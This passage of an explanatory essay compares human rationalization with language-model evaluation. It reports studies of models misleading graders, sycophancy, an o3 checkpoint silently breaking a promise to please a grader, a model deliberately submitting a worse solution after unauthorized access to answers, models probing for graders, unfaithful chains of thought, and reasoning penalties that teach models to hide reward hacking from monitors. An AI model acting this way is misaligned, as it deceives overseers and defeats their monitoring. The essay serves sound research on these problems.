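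A grader who lacks the time or knowledge to check everything relies partly on signs that the reasoning is sound, such as orderly steps, a confident tone, references and a mention of alternatives. Because these signs raise the score, training reinforces them. If adding them is easier than getting the answer right, most of the improvement in the score comes from them.

Suppose a model gets 30% of hard questions right. Its grader approves 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong answers in a plain style and 70% of wrong answers that look careful. The grader's approval rate is then

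$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41 \quad \text{(plain)} \qquad\qquad 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.76 \quad \text{(careful-looking)}$$

Changing the style raises approval by 35 percentage points, while improving accuracy to 40% in the plain style would raise it by only 7. The change of style doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it increases the share of grader-approved answers that are wrong from 34% to 64%.

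In an early experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions and write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of what people approve. The models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. The process-accountable forecasters in Chang and colleagues' tournament were also more persuasive without being more accurate, but nobody rewarded them for persuading readers who couldn't check their claims.

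Wen and colleagues then replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Outcome supervision had removed the incentive to mislead, but it left people less able to recognize a right answer.

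Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is a related fault that researchers documented early. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment has since shown that better graders may not solve the problem, because their models learned to follow other people's suggestions from a grader that never made a mistake.

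More recent models can also tailor their work to a reviewer's suspicions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported from testing its model Claude Mythos. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

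### Taking the grader's side

A model that satisfies its grader usually satisfies its users and developers too, since the grader is supposed to represent them. Ordinary behaviour therefore can't show whose approval guides the model. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader's approval from that of users and developers by giving models false beliefs about what each wanted.

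The researchers used several checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run that trained its abilities and included no safety training. They further trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences and gave no examples of models acting on them, so that the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

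Both preferences had to be in the documents. In earlier trials with only one, models tended to assume that everybody else wanted the same thing, and it was impossible to tell whom they were trying to satisfy. With two opposed preferences, the researchers could compare

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leaders want the opposite}) - R(\text{leaders want } f,\ \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

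where $R$ is how often the model does $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only with that tool. Here $f$ is breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leaders want honesty | Leaders want completion, grader wants honesty | Gap |
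|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the leaders' view that any broken commitment was a failure, followed by the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?" The checkpoint then broke its promise without telling the supervisor.

The pattern also appeared in 14 programming tasks with no moral stakes. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law on questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew relative to all three between the early and late checkpoints. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain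 on others.

These results come from one training run, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents greatly reduced how often the early checkpoint broke promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. That doesn't easily explain why the two sets' effects differed so much more later in the run. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether the late checkpoint was better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that this didn't account for the difference.

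The result resembles the way Tetlock's students shifted towards the views of a liberal or conservative listener they expected to meet. The troubling difference is that the late checkpoint sided with a grader against the supervisor it was dealing with and the leaders of the company that made it.

### Hiding the grader, or using many

If the harm comes from knowing the evaluator's preferences, hiding them can work in a single experimental session, where people receive no feedback and can only guess. A model in training can still learn them, because it receives a score for every reply and enough scores reveal even a slight preference.

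Suppose a grader approves 55% of replies that mention an alternative and 45% of equally good replies that don't. One reply of each kind reveals almost nothing about this preference. With $n$ replies of each kind, the typical chance error in the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{n}} \approx \frac{0.70}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For one pair, the error is 70 points, much larger than the real difference of 10. For 800 pairs, it is about 2.5 points, and the preference is clear. Even a small training run scores thousands of replies. The model doesn't need to do this calculation or form any idea of the grader, because the same preference repeatedly pushes the parameters in the same direction while the chance errors largely cancel. The model will therefore learn a secret standard unless the standard keeps changing.

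Using several graders is one way to achieve that. Suppose one grader adds 0.3 points for a long reply, another subtracts 0.3, and a third ignores length. If they take turns at random, length has no effect on the average reward. But if all three add 0.2 points for a confident tone, the average still includes those 0.2 points. Rotating graders cancels out the preferences they disagree about but not the ones they share. AI judges built from similar models, or human raters who follow the same instructions, may share many preferences.

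An older experiment on reward models supports this. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models. This reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models made some of the same mistakes. Combining scores worked better when the models' training had differed from the first stage than when it had differed only in the last.

The model must also be unable to tell which grader it has. Suppose one grader gives a point for short replies and another gives a point for long ones, and each scores half the tasks. A model that can't tell them apart earns half a point on average however long its replies are, so training favours neither length. If the wording of the task reveals the grader, a model that uses this clue to choose its length earns a full point every time. Training then rewards it for identifying its audience, which the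 rotation was supposed to prevent.

Models do look for such clues. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of attempts in some of their tests. This interest doesn't always show in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. Penalizing models for writing about graders might only make the remaining cases harder to see.

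Having a panel score every reply together avoids giving the model clues about whose turn it is to judge. It also rewards replies that no member objects to, much as an unknown audience encourages people to prepare for every objection. This could teach a model to deal with real counterarguments, but it could also teach it to rely on indisputable but irrelevant points, like the price of the third beer, unless at least one panel member marks them down.

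Højmark and colleagues see a deeper problem with relying on variety. A model that correctly works out what each grader wants scores as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training on those scores won't correct it. More variety could even encourage models to work out what graders want, since Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that varied training favours general strategies such as seeking reward. The experiment on o3 did not vary the graders, so it can't show whether variety does more good than harm. To find out, a developer could train one copy of a model with a single grader and another with many, give both the opposed documents, and compare how often each sides with the grader.

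## Stated reasons and actual causes in people and models

An evaluator who judges a process usually sees only an account of it, such as a doctor's case notes, a forecaster's justification or a model's chain of thought. The evaluator can judge the process from the account only if the account reflects what produced the decision. People often rationalize, giving plausible reasons that did not cause their choice, and many do so sincerely. Researchers have found similar failures in language models, sometimes with experiments that closely resemble those on people.

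### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop survey in which 52 people picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

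In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports did not match the actual effect. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for another, the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had actually influenced.

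Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out a plausible cause, not by observing the actual one. Experiments on helping strangers support this. People help less often when others are present, but participants insisted that the others had made no difference. Outsiders who only heard the experiments described also thought the presence of others would make no difference. On this theory, people report a cause correctly when it is both noticeable and plausible, because their guess then happens to be right.

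The studies don't show how often people are wrong in daily life, since Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected mistaken reports. (They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.)

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was impossible to refute. If a wrong report shows that people lack access to their thinking, and a right one is only a lucky guess, no report could count against the theory. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that meant people could not know them. The researchers learned that position affected shoppers' choices by comparing many people's choices, which no single shopper could do. Smith and Miller also criticized the statistics, and when they reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that people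 did have access to their mental processes. They suggested asking when people have such access instead of whether they do.

Beauvois and Cambon (1997) partially repeated the Nisbett and Bellows study in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, and their results fit that suggestion. People lacked access to what had determined their judgments when their task had been to form an impression, but not when it had been to memorize the information.

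Newer evidence is more favorable to people's self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at identifying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got it right, compared with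 17% for random guessing.

Morris and colleagues also paid observers to infer the weights from another person's choices. The people who had made the choices reported the weights more accurately, though they were not paid for accuracy. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did, and for films, five times as much. This is hard to reconcile with the view that accurate reports come only from theories everyone shares. The accuracy of the reports also surprised specialists. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted the correlation for homes, three predicted 0.80 and none predicted a higher value.

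The two bodies of evidence are still consistent on when reports are likely to fail. The homes' attributes were on the screen and obviously relevant, but few people would expect the position of stockings to matter. Morris and colleagues had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Group comparisons can't show which individual's explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do this. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On six trials, they then handed over what appeared to be the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. On three of these, they had secretly swapped in the rejected photograph.

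Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported only afterwards. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Most went on to explain a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, so their actual choice still had some influence on their explanation.

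The researchers call this choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it among consumers choosing jam and tea, who detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

These results show that a listener can't rely on how an explanation sounds. If false explanations are as confident and detailed as true ones, confidence and detail are no evidence of truth. This also applies to explanations from people who rate AI answers. The results don't show that people usually invent their reasons, because people care little about choices between strangers' faces.

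### Thinking differently or only talking differently

Accountability researchers have the same problem when they ask people to justify themselves. Someone who expects an interview may think more carefully, or may think as usual and prepare a better explanation. Either could win the interviewer's approval.

The timing of a warning helps show whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say. People can learn that they will be interviewed either before or after they read the evidence. Both groups can polish their answers, but only those told beforehand can read the evidence differently. In Tetlock's experiment on first impressions, accountability reduced the excessive influence of early information only in people who knew about it beforehand. If accountability changed only what people said, a late warning should have worked equally well. People warned late can still reconsider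 what they remember, but that would make the two groups more alike, so it can't explain the difference.

Once people have committed to a decision, a demand for reasons can only lead them to defend it or take it back, because it comes too late to change how they reached it. This may partly explain why, as Tetlock told Beck, most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Researchers can also ignore what people say and study the judgments themselves. In a study by de Langhe and colleagues, having to justify their predictions made students more accurate on the additive task, an improvement they could not have achieved just by preparing better explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for a similar change in method and found none. Accountability can therefore change how people think, but a better justification isn't evidence that it has.

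A model's answer may already be fixed before the model writes the first step of its chain of thought. The chain of thought may then be a defence of that answer, though it looks like the thinking that led to it because it appears first.

### Adding a hint

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements: each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the account should include every important cause, and the reasoning should meet standards such as logical correctness. They estimate that about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought relied on them to understand what happens inside the model.

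The most common test checks whether the stated reasons for an answer leave out a cause. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, it was a cause, and a complete explanation would mention it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early version that closely resembles the stocking study. They arranged the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whatever was in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned position and instead justified the answer they had picked.

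In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other open-weight reasoning models. These models write a long passage of "thinking" and then a separate answer for the user. Young gave them 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

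| Hint mentioned in the thinking | Hint mentioned in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

The hint was missing from the answer in about two thirds of cases, but from the thinking in about an eighth. Reasoning can therefore be monitorable, meaning that an observer can use it to detect the behaviour of interest, even if it isn't fully faithful. If a model mentions the professor's opinion and then presents its answer as independent, its account isn't faithful, but it gives a monitor something to investigate.

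Word searches are a crude way to measure this. They miss paraphrases, and they counted the word "source" as a mention of one kind of hint, though it could easily appear for other reasons. The choice of method even affects which hints look worst. In a companion study, an AI judge read the full reasoning and rated replies that followed the professor as the least faithful of all. In the word search, such replies were the most open, and only 2.4% did not mention the professor anywhere.

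Some of the 10,506 cases may also be ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 four-option questions wrong without any hint, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Eight of those mistakes will match the hinted wrong answer by chance, and the model has not hidden the hint's influence in those cases because the hint had none. Barez and colleagues cite a similar warning that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

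### Editing the reasoning and running it again

Another kind of test changes the reasoning to see whether the answer changes too. In the flower-bed solution, the first step gives the length of edging as 18 metres. A researcher could change this to 20 and let the model continue. If the model uses that line, it should arrive at 45 dollars. If it still answers 41 without openly correcting the planted mistake, the answer did not come from that line.

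Models choose their words partly at random, so one run proves little. Researchers can resample, which means running the continuation many times from each version and comparing how often each answer appears:

$$\text{effect of the line} = P(41 \mid \text{original line}) - P(41 \mid \text{altered line})$$

If 90 of 100 continuations from the original line reach 41, and 30 of 100 from the altered line do, the line has an effect of 60 percentage points.

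Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests of this kind in 2023. They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. Models could still reach correct answers after these changes, which suggested that some of the reasoning was rationalization. But passing the test is not always desirable, because a user would normally prefer a model that ignores a planted mistake and gives the right answer.

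Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran two such tests on five small models. The questions had two possible answers and covered four subjects: anachronisms in statements about history, logical deduction, acceptable social behaviour and the plausibility of statements about sport. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. The models changed their answers more often when the researchers substituted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, and on anachronisms every model changed more than half of its answers.

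These models mostly did not need the reasoning to reach their answers, but bad reasoning could still lead them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A test that only deletes the reasoning would miss this effect, and one that only corrupts it would overstate how much the models normally rely on it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. A model's internal activity at a given point is a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last point before the reasoning began. They averaged them over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

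$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question line up with $w$, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". Given one question the model went on to answer "yes" and one it answered "no", this measure ranked the "yes" question higher at least 98% of the time for anachronisms and social behaviour, 81% to 96% for sport and 69% to 88% for logic. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

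The weaker result for logic makes sense, because reasoning helped most there. Gemma 2 9B, for example, solved 65% of the logic problems without reasoning and 90% with it. Models seem to start with an answer unless they need to write out the steps to find it.

Predicting a model's answer doesn't prove that the model has already decided on it. A teacher can often predict how a pupil will answer an easy question before the pupil has thought about it. Cox and colleagues therefore added a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model was writing. This flipped its answer more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction.

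The results resemble choice blindness, because the models often produced reasons for the answer that the researchers had imposed. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases, a model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

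But the researchers kept pushing throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made beforehand. In a model trained to reason at length, neither kind of push changed many answers. Two other 2026 studies that Young describes provide better evidence about such models. Boppana and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing as if they were still working it out. Ye and colleagues found that text in roughly the last 15% to 30% of a reasoning chain has less and less influence on the answer.

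A model's strong initial leanings also affect its reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident small models were in an answer before they reasoned. When Mistral-7B was more confident, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives and more often supported its first answer. Reasoning raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 22% to 34% but slightly lowered it on common-sense questions, from 71% to 69%.

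A model that settles on an answer early may still explain it faithfully. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared concepts made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. So the reasoning drew on much of what supported the direct answer. But a large overlap did not reliably mean that the shared concepts had a large effect on the answer, and some important ones never appeared in the written text.

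### How the two kinds of account compare

| | A person's explanation | A model's chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Usually after the choice | Before the final answer, but sometimes after the model has settled on one |
| Can it help cause the answer? | Not if it comes afterwards | Yes, because the model reads its earlier text as it writes |
| What can researchers change? | The situation and the timing | Also the reasoning and the internal activity |
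| Why might it be wrong? | Shared theories about plausible causes, and a wish for approval | Theories learned from human writing, and whatever training rewarded |

The closest human equivalent to a chain of thought is probably thinking aloud. When a person does a long multiplication on paper, the intermediate results they write down and then use are part of the calculation. A model's text can play the same role, and apparently does on logic problems. An explanation given after a choice, like the shoppers' explanations, can't have contributed to that choice.

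Models are also much easier to test than people. Researchers can return a model to exactly the same point, change one line and run it a hundred times. A person remembers the first attempt, and nobody can replace one of their thoughts with another. Psychologists had to use card tricks and group averages to study in people what researchers can measure directly in a model.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of false reports carries over fairly well to models, since it doesn't depend on feelings. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model's computation used stored patterns to add "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the shoppers, it gave a plausible account that left out part of what had happened. It could have learned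 that account from the many explanations of addition in human writing.

Models may not share the motives behind human rationalization, which makes their omissions harder to predict. People who want approval shift their stated views towards their audience's, and people who have committed to a position defend it. An experienced interviewer can allow for both tendencies. Young's models all saw the same kinds of hint, but the share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its thinking ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of 819 answers.

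Models left a hint out of the answer more often when it involved unauthorized information (63%) than when it was a professor's opinion (39%). In a person, this pattern would suggest embarrassment. Young suspects that training caused it and does not assume an intention to deceive. Models may have learned to leave suspicious-looking material out of the answer while still using it in their thinking. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that one model's omissions resemble a person's, or even another model's.

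### Translating internal activity into text

In 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they work and why they don't solve the problem that a model's written account can leave out causes.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a short description of them. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The measure of success is

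$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original set of activations, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average over many cases. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions lost between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Each translator also reads only one of the model's many layers, about two thirds of the way through.

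Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that even a description with a perfect score can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does, just as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing its contents. Suppose a state occurs whenever a prompt is laid out like a benchmark test. The first copy might describe it as "the model believes it is being tested". If the second copy learns to rebuild the right activations from that phrase, the score will be high even if the model has no such belief.

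The score also doesn't require the description to be readable. Anthropic keeps it in ordinary English by initially training the first copy on summaries that Claude wrote and penalizing it for drifting from that style. Like a chain of thought, the description is therefore language-model text shaped by training, and it needs the same kind of testing.

Some descriptions have passed such tests. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a description indicated that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the described state influenced the rhyme. In a similar test, editing a description of which numbers would earn a reward changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld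 accept that the state affected those choices, but the test can't show whether it was a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer.

An older method, which changes a model's internal features and observes how its answer changes, checks an explanation more directly but takes much more work for each prompt. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated an internal feature associated with Texas and answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

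Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong, so it looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and uses other methods to confirm what they suggest. The descriptions have helped researchers decide where to look. For early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt implied this. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated but the reply had not.

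## What happens when written reasoning is itself rewarded

A developer can score a model's chain of thought and train on the score, as process supervision does. The developer can instead keep the text out of the reward but still read it, usually with a second model that flags suspicious passages. A third option is to ignore the text and check only the model's answers and actions.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, GPT-4o effectively monitored the stronger o3-mini. Because such monitors work well, developers may be tempted to lower a model's reward whenever the monitor flags misbehaviour.

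### Fewer shortcuts or fewer admissions

Suppose a hospital fines doctors for every departure from protocol that they record in their case notes. A doctor can avoid the fine by following the protocol or by leaving the departure out of the notes, which is often less work.

Training can produce the same result in a model that has no wish to avoid a fine. Suppose a model writes programs and earns 1 point when a program passes the tests. Its honest solutions pass 60% of the time, so they earn 0.6 on average. It can also take a shortcut that always passes the tests without solving the problem. A monitor deducts 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, so an open shortcut earns 0.5 and a silent one earns 1. In a simple model of training, the share $p_i$ of each kind of reply grows according to its reward $r_i$:

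$$p_i(k) \;\propto\; p_i(0)\,e^{k r_i}$$

where $k$ is the amount of training. If silent shortcuts are very rare at the start, the shares develop like this:

| Amount of training | Open shortcut | Silent shortcut | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| 5 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| 10 | 11% | 43% | 46% |
| 20 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

At first the penalty works as intended. Honest solutions replace some of the open shortcuts, and the total share of shortcuts falls from 41% to 35%. But silent shortcuts earn the most reward, so they eventually dominate. By the third row the model takes more shortcuts than it did at the start, while the monitor's alarms have dropped by almost three quarters. *CoT Monitoring* reports a similar benefit under light optimization, where including the monitor in the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents.

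The same formula predicts more shortcuts when developers do not score the reasoning. After 10 units of training, 97% of replies take the shortcut without the penalty, compared with 54% with it, but without the penalty the reasoning openly mentions the shortcut in nearly all of these cases. Reading the reasoning without scoring it therefore helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals, in this case by repairing the tests so that the shortcut no longer passes. Open and silent shortcuts then both lose their reward.

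### An accident at Google and another at OpenAI

Google has published figures from one such case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

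Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, to 126, then it mentioned about 80 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. So most of the 61% drop probably came from the model writing less about hacking, even in cases where it still mentioned the hack somewhere. Anyone who measured progress by the frequency of such terms would have wrongly concluded that hacking had declined.

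Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it made the model hack more, because training on a flawed reward can increase hacking without any penalty on the text. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

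OpenAI made a similar mistake with less visible consequences. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, though not of GPT-5.5. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

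The results of the two accidents are compatible. In the table above, silent shortcuts are still uncommon after a little training, so a developer who stopped there might also find no clear effect. OpenAI expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure and still aims not to grade reasoning.

### When the two rewards agree

Process supervision can avoid this kind of damage because it rewards sound steps rather than penalizing a model for admitting to hacking. In the flower-bed problem, a model that learns to add up the sides of the bed gets a better step score and more correct answers. The penalty at Google conflicted with the answer reward, because the model was still rewarded for hacking and was penalized only for writing about it.

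Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify rewards on reasoning as aligned with the reward for the output, unrelated to it or in conflict with it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite them for the finding that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. The same reward can change category. A bonus for correct steps is aligned with the answer reward as long as sound steps are the easiest way to the answer. If the model finds a shortcut, it can earn both rewards by taking the shortcut and writing steps that only look sound.

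Rewards for short reasoning are a useful test case because they push models to change their written reasoning without penalizing any particular content. Developers use them to save computing time. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that these rewards would make reasoning less monitorable and confirmed this in toy tasks. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using a fixed limit on length, a target length in the prompt, or a bonus for reasoning that was shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

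They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps another model predict the answers to related questions:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the reasoning. If a predictor is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the gain is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one, it dropped from 38% to about 21% while the reasoning became 70% shorter. In another, the reasoning became 65% shorter and the gain rose slightly.

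Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent, and not from the text leaving things out, as had happened at Google. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. Afterwards, it did so for 91% of those patients, about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but a reader could no longer reliably predict the model's answers from that.

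Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a user's views had influenced an answer, and it could do so about as well even after training had shortened the reasoning by 70%. For misleading cues in medical questions, such as a claim about what most colleagues believe, monitorability usually fell only slightly. The drop was large under the tightest length target, where one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount by which training had shortened the reasoning mattered more than its final length. A model can admit in one sentence that a user's opinion mattered, which may be why moderate pressure on length left room for it.

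### Paying for faithfulness

A developer could also reward faithful reasoning directly. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Their reward was

$$r = \begin{cases}1 + 0.3\,d & \text{if the decision is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is 1 if the completed reasoning leads to a different decision than the same reasoning cut short, and 0 if it doesn't. The idea is to pay extra when the model really uses its reasoning.

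On a measure of decision quality from 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 0.536, a model trained for accuracy alone scored 0.520, and the model trained with the faithfulness bonus scored 0.549. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training. Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to improve to questions on which every attempt makes the same wrong decision. Those attempts all earn the same reward, so training on them leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The bonus can't help there because it applies only to correct decisions. Even where it applies, it rewards reasoning that changes the decision, and reasoning can change a decision without truthfully describing why the model made it.

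*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes a bonus that is closer to rewarding candour. Researchers add a cue to a prompt, and the model gets the largest bonus when its answer follows the cue and its reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence. It gets no bonus when it does neither. This removes the advantage of staying silent, but on its own it would also reward a model more for following a bad cue and admitting it than for ignoring the cue. A developer would need a separate reward for resisting bad cues.

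### Reports without punishment

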